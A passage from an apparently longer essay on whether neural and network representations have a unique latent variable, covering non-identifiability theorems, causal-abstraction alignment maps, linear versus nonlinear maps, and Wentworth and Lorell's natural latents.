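The new templates ARᵀ, at the new strengths Rz, produce the same image. The prior doesn't distinguish the new strengths from the old ones either, because independent normal variables with equal variance have the same joint distribution after a rotation.

In the example with templates at 0 and 45 degrees, rotating the space of strengths by 45 degrees produces templates at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. An image that contained the 0-degree template at strength 1 and none of the 45-degree template now contains the new templates at strengths 0.71 and −0.71. The original and rotated models give every image the same probability, so no number of images could distinguish the two.

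A sparse prior removes most of this freedom. Suppose each original strength is zero in 90% of images, independently of the other, and varies continuously in the rest. Exactly one template is then present in 18% of images, and both are present in 1%. After the rotation, both new strengths are non-zero in that 19% of images and zero in the rest. If they were independent, both would be non-zero in only about 4% of images. The rotated model therefore violates the prior's assumption of independence, which could be detected with enough images. Only the order, sign and scale of the templates remain arbitrary.

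This result depends on images being sums of templates. Real images aren't, because objects hide one another and the brightness of a surface is its illumination multiplied by its reflectance. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that if the generative model can be any function, then for every model with two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many others produce the same distribution of observations from variables that mix the original ones. A representation is *disentangled* if each part of it follows one latent variable. A representation that is disentangled for one of these models is entangled for another, and no one can tell from the observations alone which model is true.

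One can construct such a rival model as follows:

1. Replace the value of each latent variable with the value at the same percentile of a normal distribution.
2. Rotate these normal variables, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
3. Reverse step 1, so that each new variable has the original prior, sparse or not.

If two variables are at their 90th and 50th percentiles, a 45-degree rotation gives new variables at the 82nd and 18th. Each new variable depends on both old ones. The rival model reverses all three steps before generating the observation, so it produces the same data. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for *nonlinear independent component analysis*, the problem of recovering independent variables after an unknown function has mixed them.

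A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), specifies that the theorem's proof covers only independent latent variables, although its authors expect a similar result for others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that leads a learning system to one solution rather than another. A method could therefore still work in our world, even though the theorem rules out one that works in every possible world.

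Extra information, such as labels, can also make the latent variables identifiable. Even without labels, observations in which the variables change separately can be enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few unknown concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, except for their order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

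Animals have this kind of information. When an animal turns its head, its view changes while the room stays the same, and the animal knows that it turned. The clone model of the hippocampus depends on such knowledge of actions. The theorem concerns a learner that receives only unrelated observations, so it applies less to animals than it first appears to.

Researchers can also use neural activity, which the theorem leaves out. If each neuron samples the strength of one template, then a neuron with a 0-degree template responds most to gratings at 0 degrees, and one with a rotated template responds most at 22.5 degrees. An ordinary tuning curve can therefore distinguish two models that no collection of images could distinguish. But this assumes that each neuron has its own latent variable. If neurons can carry any weighted mixture of strengths, the two models can't be told apart again, because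 the posterior in this example has the same variance in every direction.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers might be able to tell which variables a system uses from what it does with its activity. In an artificial network, they can test this by writing an algorithm with intermediate variables and checking whether the network follows it. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the two always have matching results.

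Take the addition of two-digit numbers. The algorithm might have a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the algorithm computes 27 + 64 but receives the carry from 18 + 11, its answer changes from 91 to 81. The corresponding test on a network has four steps:

1. Run the network on both sums and record the activations r₁ and r₂ in one layer.
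2. Apply an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*, which turns each list of activations into a new list of the same length.
3. Replace the entries of φ(r₁) that stand for the carry with the corresponding entries of φ(r₂).
4. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.

The network should now output 81. Researchers usually train φ so that such predictions hold as often as possible, then measure how often they hold on new pairs of inputs.

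Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the task the network solves. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, that no two inputs produce the same activations, and that every layer can produce every output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Informally, because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough φ can in effect contain a table matching each input to the answers the algorithm requires.

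Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. When φ was flexible, language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly on test sentences, even though they could not do the task. A perfect match under interventions is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm, unless something limits φ.

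One way to constrain φ is to require that it work on new kinds of input. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training data, it failed. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. So premise 3 is true of matches on a fixed range of inputs, but it is much weaker if the map must also work on inputs unlike those used to find it.

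Even a map that generalises may not be the only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several valid maps between a given network and a given algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

### Whether linear maps are a principled limit

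Most studies allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers had argued earlier that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation.

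There are good reasons to prefer linear maps. Each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a linearly coded variable in one step. Neuroscientists make the same argument for linear decoders. Linear maps have also worked in practice. In a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, no grouping of individual units revealed the expected variables, but a rotation did. In a language model with 410 million parameters, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that linear maps approached a perfect match only as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps matched at every stage of training. They find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify the intuition that it favours linear representations.

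However, networks compute nonlinear functions, so they need not store every variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, so no linear map can separate the two. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained language model. The Othello network's code for the board looked nonlinear only while researchers were looking for black and white, so a code that seems nonlinear may be linear in different variables.

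Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map on a language model to make the gender of a noun control the number of a verb, so that "the man" would lead to "is" and "the woman" to "are". English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow one. They still found such a map by adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates to a rotation. The map linked a direction that distinguishes the genders to one that controls the verb. The intervention resembles the earlier invented example with two units, except that here the direction controlling the output can be one the model ordinarily uses.

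Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same pattern for the carry in addition, a variable researchers had seriously proposed. Interventions using their map succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the result of removing two random dimensions. The model could have compensated, but this is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on those dimensions to add. The direction that distinguished the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output for the false rules, but not for a genuine case, the agreement in number between a noun and its verb.

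Restricting maps to linear ones rests on a reasonable hypothesis about what later processing can easily read, but the definition of representation doesn't require this restriction, and it isn't enough to rule out false matches. Researchers can test the hypothesis for a particular network and supplement the restriction with removal experiments and new inputs.

The sceptic's conclusion also doesn't follow from the three premises alone, since each concerns only one kind of evidence. Tuning curves can distinguish models that images cannot, and removing activity can count against a match that other interventions support. To establish that z has no unique value, the sceptic would need two candidates that agree on all the evidence together.

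### One answer, several or none

Someone who thinks there is one correct latent variable can accept that the evidence is often incomplete and still expect one explanation to be best. The Othello network is a strong example for this view, because ownership of the pieces describes the network's activity and its response to interventions more simply than their colour does.

The view that a network can misrepresent its input depends on a preference for simple descriptions. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that detects whether two objects are the same but gets one pair wrong. It can be described as an imperfect detector of sameness or as a perfect detector of "the same, except for this pair". Under the second description it never makes a mistake, so anyone who thinks that it misrepresents the pair has to prefer the first, which is simpler but less accurate. Geiger and colleagues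 suggest two possible justifications for this preference. The simpler description may predict better in new cases, or the larger system may treat the wrong response as an error and correct it.

Others think that several descriptions can be right for different purposes. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that investigators name the factors in their models and then treat them as real. Everitt held that a latent variable contains nothing beyond the observed variables and what the model specifies, though it may still be useful. Joshi and colleagues explain how the description a researcher needs depends on the purpose. To sort texts into two classes, a researcher can use a description that mixes the latent variables in any way that still lets a linear boundary separate the classes. To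 steer a model, it may be enough to identify the group of dimensions that a concept occupies. To edit one piece of knowledge without changing the rest, a researcher needs the individual variables.

Neel Nanda and others have proposed that interpretability researchers judge methods by how well they do on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would hold on the test but fail elsewhere. This objection is weaker for a monitor that will only process inputs like those in the test.

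Joshi and colleagues hold that what researchers can identify depends on which interactions are available to them. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a set of experiments on a model identifies a group of explanations that those experiments can't tell apart, and new experiments may divide the group. This describes the evidence well, but it doesn't imply that the facts depend on the experiments, since one filing was magnetised before anyone tested it. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that there are differences no possible interaction could reveal. The dispute about whether the frog's cells represent food might be such a case, because the rival accounts can agree on every measurement.

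In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects a premise that all these positions share, arguing that the metaphor of a neural code is misleading. When researchers find that spikes encode an experimental parameter, the relation depends on details of the experiment that the spikes don't carry, much as the lamp neuron's tuning depended on the tube. Brette also argues that spikes are events that affect other neurons in a continuous loop with the body and the world, rather than symbols at one stage of a chain. On this view, asking which variable the activity stands for may be the wrong way to explain what it does.

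Brette's criticism applies strongly to claims that a cell encodes the stimulus s whatever the context. It applies less strongly to claims about the latent variable z, because Brette accepts that perception requires an internal model, although he doubts that neural codes can express one. The chain s → o → z → r is a simplification because it leaves out how an animal's actions change its next observation, but models such as the clone model already include actions.

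### When two systems' latent variables must agree

Even without a unique z, some variables may be common to every good model of the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must be so. They consider two systems, A and B, that predict two parts of an observation, o₁ and o₂. Each system has its own latent variable, z_A or z_B. They assume two things:

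- *Agreement*: both systems give the same probabilities to every combination of o₁ and o₂.
- *Mediation*: once a system's latent variable is known, o₁ provides no further information about o₂. This holds for z_A in A's model and for z_B in B's.

A latent variable is *natural* if it satisfies mediation and its value can be calculated from either o₁ or o₂ alone (*redundancy*). Wentworth and Lorell prove that if z_A is natural, it is a function of z_B, whatever z_B is, so anyone who knew the value of z_B could calculate z_A.

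Redundancy means that one can calculate z_A from either o₁ or o₂ and always get the same result. Mediation means that o₁ and o₂ are independent given z_B, so the two results are also independent given z_B. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so each value of z_B allows only one value of z_A.

The converse also holds, so no weaker condition on z_A would give the same guarantee. System B could use o₁ as its latent variable, because once o₁ is known, it carries no further information about o₂. By the same reasoning, B could use o₂. For z_A to be a function of B's variable in both cases, o₁ and o₂ must each determine z_A, which is the redundancy condition.

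If two patches of the wall in the first example have the same paint and lighting, each sends the same amount of light. This amount is a natural latent, because either patch reveals it and nothing else connects them. The shade of the paint isn't a natural latent, because the amount of light doesn't determine it. The theorem guarantees that every system that meets the conditions has a latent variable that determines the amount of light, but this variable need not distinguish the shade of the paint from the lighting.

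The experimenter's orientation variable can also be natural for some images and not others. Suppose the patches of a large grating differ only by weak noise that is independent across patches once the orientation is known. Each patch then determines the orientation almost exactly, so orientation is approximately natural. In a natural scene, the orientation at one point is often a poor predictor of the orientation elsewhere, so there is no similar reason for a system adapted to such scenes to treat orientation as a shared variable.

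Exact redundancy is rare, but the theorem still applies when the errors are small. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and notes which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Knowing the second 1,000 flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that result, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Their other examples include the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which one can estimate precisely from any sizeable portion of the gas.

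Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement about any other kind of latent variable. It also requires both systems to make the same predictions and divide the observation into the same parts, and an animal and an experimenter may not do so. Even when all the conditions hold, the function from z_B to z_A may be too complicated for anyone to find, or for system B to use.

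The theorem allows B's latent variable to be simply o₁. Such a system would copy part of its input, as the retina roughly does, and an observer could still calculate z_A from the copy. The theorem therefore guarantees that an observer could decode z_A, but leaves open whether the system uses z_A as a variable of its own. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to do so, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything o₁ and o₂ share, which would suit a system with limited capacity. Their argument for this is informal, and they have not proved it.
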